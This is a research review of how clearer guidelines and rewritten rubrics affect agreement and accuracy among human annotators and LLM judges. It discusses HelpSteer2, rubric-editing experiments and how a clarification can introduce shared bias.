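Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, a dataset from NVIDIA, gave about 200 annotators detailed guidelines with examples and a test on 35 responses. But only one person scored each response, so there were no disagreements from which to learn. (The paper does report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383, but for 12 volunteers who ranked the answers of finished models.)

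The next version had at least three annotators for every response. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that they clarified several edge cases as the work went on, such as whether a response's coherence depends on earlier turns of the conversation and how to score helpfulness when the request itself is unclear. Agreement rose sharply. The table gives agreement as a weighted Cohen's kappa, in which each disagreement counts in proportion to the square of the gap between the two scores.

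| Attribute | Kappa at first | After improvements | After removing disputed samples | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.06 |

Besides the clarifications, the "improvements" included at least two human reviews of every annotation and the removal of annotators who often disagreed with others. When the first three annotators' scores differed widely, two more annotators scored the response, and only the three scores that agreed best stayed in the dataset. Responses had 3.41 annotators on average, so about a fifth of them received the two extra scores.

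Keeping only the three closest scores can greatly raise agreement. If five people give pass-or-fail verdicts, at least three always match, so this method would produce perfect agreement even if all five had guessed. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, but the method still removes the widest gaps, and this version of kappa weights a three-point gap nine times as heavily as a one-point gap.

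In the last step, Wang and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, and no annotator changed a score. This filtering alone raised kappa by about 0.08 for helpfulness and for correctness, which correlates closely with helpfulness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which barely correlate with it.

It is impossible to say how much the clarifications contributed at the earlier stage. Correctness gained as much as helpfulness, even though the paper's example clarifications concern helpfulness and coherence. Other clarifications may have covered correctness, or most of the gain may have come from the filtering. In total, about half of all annotations were excluded from the dataset. When Zhang and colleagues put them back for *Diverging Preferences*, they found a weighted kappa of 0.389, although they may have calculated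 it from preferences between responses rather than the scores themselves.

### A randomized test of detailed guidelines

The best evidence that guidelines alone can make people agree comes from a study of hate speech, not AI outputs. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 crowdworkers to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All 60 labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. An earlier panel of three had split two to one on every post.

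| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Control | Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |

The short definition, which says that a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group or its members, had no visible effect. The control group agreed no more than the people who gave their personal opinions, and the posts that divided the two groups did not differ systematically. Agreement was far higher with the detailed guidelines. Chance agreement, calculated from the table, is between 67% and 71% for all three groups, so the gain did not come from more lopsided verdicts.

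This experiment avoids the problems of HelpSteer2 because the groups were random and nobody was excluded for disagreeing. However, it has no placebo group, so the length of the guidelines alone may explain part of the gain. How far the result applies to AI outputs is also uncertain. Whether a post attacks a protected group is a narrower question than which of two answers is more helpful, and detailed rules are probably easier to write for it.

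Röttger and colleagues use the experiment to argue that dataset builders should decide what disagreement means before labeling starts. In the descriptive approach, labels record what different people believe, and guidelines that push people toward one answer would spoil the data. In the prescriptive approach, labels apply one chosen standard, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. The revision loop makes sense only for prescriptive labeling. RLHF instructions often mix the two approaches. For example, InstructGPT's labelers had to follow a ranking of criteria but settle borderline cases by what they would like to receive.

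### Criteria that change during judging

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that developers often work out their standard while reading outputs, a pattern the paper calls "criteria drift". Prescriptive labeling, by contrast, assumes that the developer already knows the standard and only has to write it down.

Nine people who build products with language models tried EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging outputs and writes automatic checks for those criteria. The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had to extract up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool picked the checks that best matched their grades.

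Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, at first failed any output with an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant had to reconsider what the rule about hashtags was for after noticing that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

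When criteria change, earlier grades may no longer fit them. Several participants went back to change their grades. One instead twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Such labels would look reliable in a consistency check but would not reflect what the person now thinks.

People can also use the same words for different standards, even in a rule as seemingly clear as "no hashtags." One participant meant that the model should ignore any entity that appeared as a hashtag, while another wanted "Nike" extracted without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and matched the second participant's grades but not the first's.

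This study was small, gave participants up to 40 minutes with an unfamiliar tool, and didn't measure how many verdicts changed. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they happened to see, and a new prompt or model would produce different ones. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a grading rubric as they see more students' mistakes. RLHF has the same difficulty, since training changes the outputs that labelers see. In an early version of Ziegler and colleagues' project, labelers scored texts from 1 to 10, and the scores drifted as they got used to the changing model.

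When a developer judging outputs for their own product changes a criterion, the new version may better describe what they wanted all along, but a hired labeler who quietly changes a criterion has departed from the guidelines. The developer can handle both cases by reading a varied sample of outputs before writing the rules, and by sending old outputs back for relabeling whenever a rule changes. Criteria drift is another reason for a re-judging study to include the retest control described earlier.

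### How many disputes could clearer guidelines settle?

*Diverging Preferences* reports that underspecified tasks contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For example, a user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One response described itself as a robust, scalable server, while the other showed a command prompt and waited for input. Guidelines can't settle which one the user wanted, but they can include a rule for choosing between responses when a request has several reasonable readings.

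Developers could settle many more disputes if they are also willing to make rules about style. A rule could favor the shorter of two complete answers, specify when to use headings, or set a policy for refusals. About refusals, 20% of the MultiPref disputes involved comparisons between two of them, where labelers may have differed over how a model should decline.

Rules help much less with two of the causes. One is aesthetic taste, as when a user asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" and gets two competent poems. The other is errors in a response. A labeler who overlooks a mistake will also overlook it under a better guideline, unless the guideline requires them to check facts.

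| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes involving errors | 14% | 24% |
| Disputes involving aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Disputes involving either, at most | 28% | 46% |
| Disputes involving neither, at least | 72% | 54% |

A sufficiently detailed rulebook could in principle address at least 72% of the MultiPref disputes and at least 54% of the HelpSteer2 disputes, even if no dispute involved both errors and taste. Clearer guidelines could therefore settle about a fifth of disputes if they only cover how to handle unclear requests, and more than half if they also specify the developer's preferences on length, format, complexity and refusals.

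These percentages are rough. Zhang and colleagues developed their categories on 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and tested them on 50 more. The three authors who sorted the test pairs agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The estimate also assumes that labelers would follow every rule.

Most of the additional disputes would end because the developer had made a choice, without anyone learning what users want. For a descriptive dataset, a rule about style would erase the information the labels were supposed to capture.

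### Explaining the rubric as people rate

A developer can also explain the guidelines to labelers as they work, without rewriting them. In a controlled 2026 study, people rated AI-written code in Python, Java, JavaScript, Go and Swift on qualities such as readability, modularity and style. They gave more than 2,400 ratings, some without help and some with feedback from an AI system that explained how to interpret the rubric. The feedback raised Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently raters' scores rise and fall together, by up to 0.19. The largest gains were for Python and Swift.

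The researchers attribute the gain to the removal of ambiguity, and say that raters kept their diversity of judgment. Shared advice could produce a similar gain by itself, though. If raters' scores vary equally, Cronbach's alpha for three raters is

α = 3r / (1 + 2r)

where r is the average correlation between two raters' scores. Suppose r is 0.33, which makes alpha 0.60. Now suppose all three raters see the same advice about each piece of code, and their new scores give it a weight of 40% and their own impression 60%. Even if the advice has nothing to do with the quality of the code, as long as it varies as much as the raters' own scores, r rises to 0.54 and alpha to 0.78.

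That is a gain of 0.18, almost as large as the biggest one in the study, although nobody understands the rubric any better. If the code's quality was the only thing the raters' original scores had in common, the advice also lowers the correlation between each rater's scores and true quality from 0.58 to 0.48.

With the feedback, scores for readability and understandability also became closely correlated (0.85). The researchers took this as a sign of more coherent ratings, but it could also happen if the advice treated the two qualities as nearly the same.

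The shared-advice explanation is strongest if the feedback commented on the code people were about to rate. If it only explained the rubric, raters would have had no shared opinion of a particular program to copy. A cleaner test would give one group general explanations of the rubric and another group comments on each program, then have both groups rate new code without help. If the feedback had taught people to read the rubric the same way, they should still agree on the new code.

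## When judges agree more but are no more often right

People who receive the same advice about a program may agree on its quality without judging it any better. To find out whether a clarification has had this effect, a researcher needs reference labels that were not used to write it. In two experiments from October 2026 that had such labels, judges agreed more after a clarification but showed little sign of having become more accurate.

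### Rewriting the clauses that divide judges

Han and Kim automated a plausible way to repair rubrics, which is to find the clauses that judges disagree about and have a model rewrite them. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first split each rubric into sub-criteria. Five judges (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) then applied every sub-criterion to a development set of outputs, answering pass, fail or "not applicable" and giving a short reason. Han and Kim measured disagreement on each sub-criterion as the share of the ten possible pairs of judges whose verdicts differed.

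For each quality being scored, the editor rewrote the most contested sub-criteria, up to five and never more than half. It received their wording, the outputs that had split the judges, and the judges' reasons, but no human labels. If the judges had unanimously passed some outputs and unanimously failed others, the rewritten sub-criterion also included one or two pairs of these as examples. In the control, the editor rewrote an equal number of sub-criteria drawn at random from the rest, in the same way.

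The clearest results come from SummEval, a set of news summaries that three experts had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The last column of the table compares the judges' average score with the experts' average.

| Rubric for the summaries | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Original, laid out as a list of sub-criteria | 0.556 | 0.480 |
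| List with contested clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| List with randomly chosen other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |
| Original, rewritten once as a whole | 0.570 | 0.501 |

Rewriting the contested clauses raised alpha by 0.069 over the original (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092) and by 0.074 over the control (0.047 to 0.097). The rewrite removed about a sixth of the judges' disagreement. Random edits had almost no effect on agreement, so disagreement on the development set identified which clauses to edit if the only goal is agreement.

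Agreement with the experts did not detectably change. Tau differed from the original by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). Ignoring ties, a rise of 0.02 in tau means that judges and experts put one more pair of summaries in every hundred in the same order, so even the upper end of the interval would be a small gain.

The comparison with the original also includes the effect of turning the rubric into a list, which may have lowered agreement with the experts. The control, which used random edits, has the same list layout. The contested edits look slightly worse than this control, as agreement with experts was 0.022 lower (−0.043 to 0.000). Agreement was also lower on the other two datasets, but every interval included zero.

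### Two datasets without a clear effect

The other datasets were HealthBench, in which physicians had marked whether answers in medical conversations met given criteria, and USR, in which people had rated replies in conversations about a supplied fact. The table shows how much the rewritten clauses changed the results on all three datasets, with 95% intervals. Each dataset has its own measure of agreement with people, so values in the last column can't be compared between rows.

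| Dataset | Agreement among judges, against the original | Agreement among judges, against the control | Agreement with people, against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

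Two of the intervals for HealthBench and USR exclude zero, but neither result remains significant after correction for nine comparisons. The USR gain is also below Han and Kim's threshold of 0.05.

The procedure had little chance to work on HealthBench. The editor changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those 5 covered 15% of the judgments. Raising alpha by 0.05 from 0.375 would have required overall disagreement to fall by 8%. If the edited criteria were about as disputed as the others, disagreement under them would have had to fall by more than half. Only the wording of the five changed, because none had a suitable pair of examples. On USR, judges already agreed well on several qualities, and the dataset is small. Han and Kim can't tell which of these causes mattered.

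The SummEval result has limits too. Three of the five judges are Claude models, and so is the editor, which may write clauses that Claude models tend to interpret the same way. The other two judges are small models from two other companies. The editor revised each clause only once, and a second revision based on the remaining disputes might have done better or worse.

The experts' scores are another possible limit. The experts worked from the original guidelines, so they too had to decide what the ambiguous clauses meant. If they read a clause differently from one another, their average score mixes those readings, and scores based on a single clarified reading could not match it closely.

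### Disagreement does not show which reading is right

Suppose a rubric says a summary should contain only important information. Three judges take "important" to mean essential to the main event, and two take it to mean anything a reader would want to know. The two readings lead to different verdicts on 100 summaries. On each of these summaries, four of the ten pairs of judges agree (three pairs that share the stricter reading and one that shares the looser). If the human annotators used the looser reading, the judges match them on these summaries 40% of the time on average.

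An editor now writes the stricter reading into the rubric. All five judges agree on all 100 summaries, but their verdicts never match the annotators'. If the editor had chosen the looser reading, the judges would also have agreed on every summary, and their verdicts would always have matched the annotators'. The editor can't tell which reading to choose from the judges' original verdicts, because those are the same in both cases. If the editor chooses wrongly, all the judges make the same error, whereas before their errors were scattered.

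Han and Kim offer this explanation for their result. The editor rewrote six clauses for SummEval, so it may have matched the experts' reading on some and not others, leaving the total about the same. The prompt-based rewriter from He and colleagues, which selected revisions by agreement alone, lacked the same information.

Selecting clauses by disagreement also misses clauses that judges misapply in the same way. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response fails if it asks the user follow-up questions. In a trial run before the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed an invented response made up entirely of follow-up questions. Haiku correctly concluded in its explanation that the response failed, but still returned a pass. This criterion was not one of the five later selected for rewriting.

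### Adding a decision procedure and worked examples

A clarification with more content might do better than a few rewritten clauses. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) to sort requirements by whether a fixed procedure can check them or they need judgment. A fixed procedure can check that a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, but not that a disclosure is "adequate". The study re-judged the same items under a changed rubric, though the items were requirements rather than AI outputs.

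Rhodes tried two changes to the rubric. The first, a placebo, restated it as a procedure without adding anything. The second added a four-step decision procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. The second version was about three and a half times as long as the first, so the placebo controls for rewording but not for length. An item counts as contested if the four models don't all give the same answer.

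| Source of the requirements | Items | Contested, original rubric | Contested, restated rubric | Contested, procedure and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 175 | 65% | 59% | 34% |
| Guidance from FINRA, which regulates US brokers | 56 | 52% | 55% | 32% |
| Rules for an AI agent that handles credit | 73 | 33% | 40% | 33% |

Restating the rubric left the contested share about the same, although individual models changed 6.6% to 16.3% of their answers. The procedure and examples cut the contested share by 30.9 points for the EU AI Act and 19.6 points for FINRA. Retest variation probably wasn't the cause, because three of the four models repeated 97% to 99% of their answers when Rhodes reran the original rubric months later; the fourth had changed version by then. For the credit agent's rules, the longer rubric resolved 12 disagreements but created 12 new ones.

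With the longer rubric, the models became unanimous on 71 items from the two regulatory texts that they had previously contested. The published percentages make it possible to work out how their new answers compare with the reference labels:

| | Models now answer "fixed procedure" | Models now answer "needs judgment" |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label is "fixed procedure" | 24 | 29 |
| Reference label is "needs judgment" | 1 | 17 |

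The new consensus was right on 41 of the 71 items (57.7%), compared with 35 (49.3%) for the models' majority vote under the original rubric. The six-item gain could be due to chance. Ignoring the rubric and always giving the more common answer, "fixed procedure", would have been right on 53 items (74.6%). In all but one of the consensus's errors, the models unanimously said that a requirement needed a judge when a fixed procedure would have been enough.

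Rhodes compares this with the items on which the models had agreed from the start, where they were right 88.8% of the time. Those items were presumably easier, but the comparison still suggests that even if a panel's unanimous verdicts are usually correct, the extra unanimous verdicts a new rubric produces may not be.

Rhodes then replaced the eight worked examples with eight others that were equally correct, and left the rest of the long rubric unchanged. The models became unanimous on 58 items and were right on 44 of them, or 75.9%. There was no reason beforehand to expect an 18-point difference between the two sets of examples. Part of the difference may come from which disputes were settled. The reported overlap implies that about 50 items became unanimous with both sets, 21 only with the first and 8 only with the second. The difference could therefore arise even if the models gave mostly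 the same answers on the 50 shared items.

The experiment's main weakness is that a model assigned the reference labels for both regulatory texts. It worked from the text of the requirements using its own scheme, without seeing the four models' answers. Rhodes had one person label 53 FINRA rules as a check, but only for the original rubric. Because 29 of the panel's 30 errors go in one direction, the panel and the reference model may simply apply different thresholds. Human labels would be needed to determine which is wrong. The figures still show that the four models came to agree with one another much more than with the reference.

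### Why the majority of models is a poor guide

An editor without human labels could always adopt the reading that most judges hold. This works if models usually read a rubric as people do. On the 71 items above, the earlier majority was right about half the time. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) also offers evidence from human labels that models can share a standard that people do not.

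They used 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models rated each answer for language quality, hallucinations (made-up content) and task quality (meeting requirements that a judge can verify). The table gives the average correlation between two raters' scores. The last column is an added calculation of the correlation expected between a model and a person if both were noisy measures of the same thing. It is the square root of the product of the first two columns and assumes that raters' random errors are independent.

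| Rubric | Two models | Two people | A model and a person | A model and a person, if they measured the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language quality | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.50 |

On language quality, two models agree as well as two people do, but a model and a person agree only 58% as well. Noise can't explain the gap, because it would also have lowered agreement between models. The figure is 66% on hallucinations and 88% on task quality, where the answer is easier to check. On language quality and hallucinations, the models must share something that people don't. One possibility comes from a separate set of medical answers, where the models rewarded medically complete advice, while people cared more about whether the care was affordable and the answer reassuring.

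Averaging more models reduces noise but doesn't remove the errors they share. Mukherjee and colleagues compared averages of one to five models with the mean score of two people, then extrapolated to an unlimited number of models. For language quality, the correlation (converted here from the angles in the paper) rises from 0.25 for one model to 0.40 for an unlimited number, compared with 0.43 for a third person. For hallucinations, the correlation is 0.43 for an unlimited number of models and 0.44 for the third person, a gap too small to mean much after such an extrapolation. On task quality, the average of just two models does as well as the third person.

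The result may not generalize widely. Only one of these rubrics had answers a judge could verify, and the gap between model–model and model–human agreement ranged from large in Bengali to almost zero in Telugu.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared mistakes directly. Among ten model judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

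n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For ten judges this is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the figure above 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8. Rewriting a clause around the majority's reading would therefore often mean following a handful of independent opinions, and the correlation was even higher among the most accurate models they tested.

### Dropping disputed criteria instead

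A developer who doesn't know which reading is right can remove the criterion. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *CalibratedRubric* and found that the remaining verdicts agreed better with people, which seems to contradict Han and Kim.

Chen and colleagues count the outputs on which all judges give the same verdict under a criterion, add one, divide by the total number of outputs plus two, and keep the criterion if the result is at least 0.80. With ten outputs, a criterion needs at least nine unanimous verdicts, because nine give 10/12, or 0.83, and eight give only 0.75. The procedure uses no human labels and needs at least three judges. On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, filtering criteria this way raised kappa between the panel's majority verdicts and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. Looser thresholds gave smaller gains.

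As with the filtering in HelpSteer2, no judge changed a verdict. Kappa rose because the second figure leaves out the criteria that judges had found hard to apply consistently. Dropping those criteria helps if they only added noise. But if people care a lot about a disputed criterion, such as whether legal advice is practical, verdicts under the filtered rubric will match theirs on each remaining criterion and still miss what they wanted. A better test of the filter would compare the outputs' overall scores with people's overall ranking, before and after filtering.

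Other results in the same paper are consistent with the view that agreement among models is a poor guide to how people would judge. On two sets of financial tasks, where a model supplied the reference labels, a criterion's unanimity score correlated at 0.59 and 0.56 with how well the verdicts on it matched those labels. On JudgmentBench, where people supplied the labels, the correlation was only 0.13. After filtering, the models were still systematically more lenient than people, passing 56% to 63% of items compared with 47%.

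The gain on JudgmentBench is hard to interpret for two more reasons. Chen and colleagues report how many criteria survived on the financial tasks (286 of 624 and 81 of 195) but not on the legal ones, so the improvement may be based on only a few criteria. They also describe the JudgmentBench panel in one place as a mix of people and models. If those people's verdicts also counted toward the human labels, the panel and the labels would agree partly because they included the same verdicts.

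Dropping a criterion at least avoids committing the panel to the wrong reading of it. This works better for a rubric with many overlapping criteria than for one with four, where each criterion may be the only one that covers its subject.

### What people have to supply

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, used human preferences to choose criteria. They had a model compare 1,000 pairs of responses, list criteria on which the responses differed, and merge these into a rubric of 20. At first they favored criteria that separated many pairs. Length, for example, separates many pairs, but it doesn't help predict preferences if people prefer the longer response only half the time. They then kept only criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher.

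The selected rubric made model judges predict people's choices on new pairs more accurately but agree with one another slightly less. Two rubrics from other methods also show that agreement and accuracy are only loosely connected.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Accuracy on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| PReMISE, before selection | 0.531 | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, after selection | 0.499 | 68.6% |
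| AgentEval | 0.582 | 68.2% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 68.7% |

These are averages over four datasets. Of the rubrics compared, Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement and, by a very small margin, the highest accuracy. A developer who had picked the PReMISE rubric by agreement would have kept the less accurate version. However, the method requires preferences worth predicting, and Roy and colleagues exclude rules that should override preferences, such as safety limits. With the smallest judge they tested, the selected rubric was also less accurate than no rubric.

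In *RubricBench* (2026), two people chose the better response in each of 100 pairs. They were right 92.0% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61.0% of the time with rubrics written by a model. A model judge's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 54.0% with the same change. Guessing would give about 50%. Competent judges therefore can't be relied on to notice a misleading rubric and correct for it.

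If the reference labels already exist, the annotators' full guidelines may show how they were told to interpret the rubric. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) gave four small models either a short rubric or the guidelines that people had used to rate a shopping chatbot's replies. For toxicity, the guidelines raised agreement with people for all four models. Llama 3.1 8B went from an alpha of −0.539 to 0.644. Much of that gain came from correcting the model's partial reversal of the scale, since flipping its scores alone would have raised alpha to 0.391. For bias and personalization, the guidelines raised agreement for some models and lowered it for others, so even the right document isn't enough without a check against human labels.

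Annotators may also follow a rule that nobody has written down. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes a judge that assesses whether an AI facilitator should speak up in a group discussion. With its first rubric, the judge agreed poorly with 20 human annotators (a kappa of 0.29). A review of the agreements and disagreements showed that people considered the state of the conversation first and then the proposed action. With a new rubric that followed those two steps, the judge reached a kappa of 0.70 on 50 decisions. If the researchers used the same 50 decisions to revise the rubric, part of the gain would not carry over to new decisions.

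Human reviewers' reasons are useful even when their verdicts are already known. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes about 50 revisions to a judge's instructions, which raised kappa with human reviewers from 0.37 to 0.55. The researchers compared the judge's reasoning with the reviewers' notes and rejected edits that led to the right score for the wrong reason, which a comparison of verdicts alone would have missed. Kappa could also differ by about 0.13 between runs of the same instructions, so choosing the version with the highest kappa would have partly rewarded luck.

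Deciding between two known readings takes few labels if the developer chooses outputs on which the readings lead to different verdicts. Suppose people who know the intended reading apply it correctly 80% of the time. If five such outputs are labeled independently, the majority of the labels will favor the intended reading 94% of the time. If only one output in 20 separates the readings, a random sample would need about 100 labels to include five useful ones. Disagreement among model judges is most helpful here, because the developer can use it to choose which outputs people should label. If people who know what the user wanted also split between the readings, their labels can't show which is right, and the developer has to choose a standard.

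Testing the finished clarification requires a second set of human labels, on outputs not used in writing it. This set can also be small, because a panel's accuracy can change only where its verdict changed. People need to label only those outputs, or a random sample if there are many. In Rhodes's experiment, human labels for the items where the new consensus differed from the old majority would have been enough to show which was right more often.

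## How clarification can introduce bias

If a clarification is based on the wrong reading of the instructions or rubric, every judge makes the same error. This biases the verdicts, shifting them in one direction away from what the developer meant to measure.

### When less disagreement means more error

A judge's expected squared error has two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Variance is the square of the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. Suppose the judges' scores are unbiased and have a spread of 1 point, and a clarification then cuts the spread to 0.4 points but shifts every score by 1 point.

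| | One judge | Average of five independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0² + 1² = 1.00 | 0² + 1²/5 = 0.20 |
| After | 1² + 0.4² = 1.16 | 1² + 0.4²/5 = 1.03 |

A single judge's scores get slightly worse, but the error of the five-judge average grows fivefold, because averaging reduces spread but not bias. The same cut in spread would improve a single judge's scores if it added less than 0.92 points of bias. For the average of five judges, the limit is 0.41 points. Training a reward model on thousands of labels resembles averaging a very large panel. Random errors mostly cancel, but the model learns any consistent preference in the labels, such as a preference for longer answers.

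If clarification shifts every output's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, although the shift can change which outputs pass a fixed threshold. Bias does more damage when it favors one type of output, because it can then change which model scores highest.

### The author's reading replaces the others

Judges may follow a rule even if they think it is wrong. Five experienced English teachers at a Korean university graded short essays, then regraded some of them with a rubric that emphasized ideas over grammar. They changed 18 of 25 grades, and each teacher's average rose. Two thought the rubric suited the task poorly but applied it anyway. Another raised her grades because the rubric described a C more leniently than she would have.

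Before they saw the rubric, most of the teachers had paid close attention to grammar, which is a reasonable way to grade a language course. Their new grades no longer reflected that emphasis. A developer wants this change if the rubric's author has the authority to set the standard, but the change is bias if the author only meant to explain an existing standard. Such bias occurred when the rewriter in He and colleagues' study turned a duty to oppose torture into a duty not to promote it.

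Changing who writes the checklist can reverse almost every verdict. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares two checklists for the same set of reports. With six hand-written checks, model judges passed 95.8% to 100% of the correct reports, depending on the judge. With a model-generated checklist, they passed 0% to 4.2%. Two judges using the same checklist must therefore have agreed on at least 91% of the correct reports, so either checklist would have looked excellent if measured only by agreement among its own judges. Two judges using different checklists could have agreed on at most 9%.

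Part of the problem was the number of checks. Of the correct reports, 20.8% passed with the first four generated checks, 2.1% with the first eight and 4.2% with all twelve. If a report has to pass every check, a good report with a 90% chance of passing each of twelve independent checks has only a 28% chance of passing overall. An editor who splits one vague criterion into several can therefore make a rubric much harsher by accident.

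The original instructions may also be biased, so a shift after clarification can be an improvement. When the judges in the same experiment worked without a rubric, Claude Sonnet passed every report that had missed a finding, Claude Haiku passed 83.3% of them and Claude Opus passed 75.0%. The judges had no instruction to check for completeness, and the hand-written checklist corrected this.

### Examples become templates

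Examples can narrow a rule to the cases they show. The best evidence comes from people who wrote test questions, not from judges. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets that crowdworkers had written by following instructions with examples. On average, 72.7% of a dataset's examples shared one word pattern, such as "How long", and 60.5% of the items that workers then wrote followed it. In one dataset, 36% of the examples asked for a name, but 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions did. When the researchers collected items for two of the datasets without showing any examples, the patterns were much less common.

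The narrowing affected models trained on the data. A small language model trained only on items with the pattern reached an average F1 of 55.9 on new items with the pattern and 42.2 on items without it.

People inventing questions have more reason to copy an example than people judging answers, so the effect on judges may be weaker. Judges could still reward answers for resembling the example. If a rubric illustrates "well supported" with a summary that cites journal articles, judges may fail a summary that cites official statistics, although the rule covers both. In Rhodes's experiment, swapping one correct set of examples for another changed how often the model judges' new consensus was right, so model judges are at least sensitive to the choice of examples.

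Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each annotator a different random sample of examples from a varied pool. Doing the same with judges would turn some of their shared bias into differences between individual judges. They would agree less, but the panel's average could become more accurate.

### Easily checked features displace quality

Judges agree more easily about whether an answer mentions side effects than about whether it gives good medical advice, so editors who want agreement tend to replace judgments of quality with features that are quick to check. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which breaking broad criteria into yes-or-no questions raised agreement among twelve model judges by 0.45 on average. In another experiment it describes, by Ruan and colleagues, models covered more than two-thirds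 of the items on experts' checklists, but the best model's F1 score for the task was only 33.4 out of 100. Coverage was only weakly correlated with accuracy, so an answer could address most of the right topics and still get much of the content wrong.

Rewarding a feature that seems close to quality can still favor one type of output. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports. It mentions that Google's system gave 111 citations with 81% accuracy, while Perplexity's gave 31 with 90% accuracy. Judges could consistently apply a rubric that defines "well supported" by the number of accurate citations, which favors Google's system by about 90 to 28, or one that uses the share of citations that are accurate, which favors Perplexity's.

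Checklists may also favor length. In the same tests, longer reports from Google's and OpenAI's systems tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. Sharma and colleagues think this is mostly because longer reports contain more information. They note that a proper test would vary the length of a report while keeping its information the same.

### Essay graders and spelling

*Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing* (Rezaei and Lovorn, 2010) tested whether a rubric stops graders from giving too much weight to an easily noticed feature. Rezaei and Lovorn wrote two essays on globalization. One was polished but didn't properly answer the question, while the other answered it fully but contained 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure. Education students, many of them new teachers, and business students each graded one essay, first without a rubric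 and then with one. The rubric assigned only 10 of its 100 points to writing mechanics.

| Essay | Graders | Without rubric | With rubric | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, doesn't answer | Education | 79.55 | 68.00 | −11.55 |
| Polished, doesn't answer | Business | 67.83 | 58.38 | −9.45 |
| Answers, with errors | Education | 72.78 | 58.50 | −14.28 |
| Answers, with errors | Business | 73.10 | 59.19 | −13.91 |

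All four groups gave lower grades with the rubric, but the essay that answered the question lost more, when the rubric should have had the opposite effect. The difference averages 3.6 points across the two kinds of graders, and the paper's test statistics imply a 95% interval of about 1 to 6. The spread of grades also grew in every group, from 10–13 points to 14–15, so both parts of the error probably increased.

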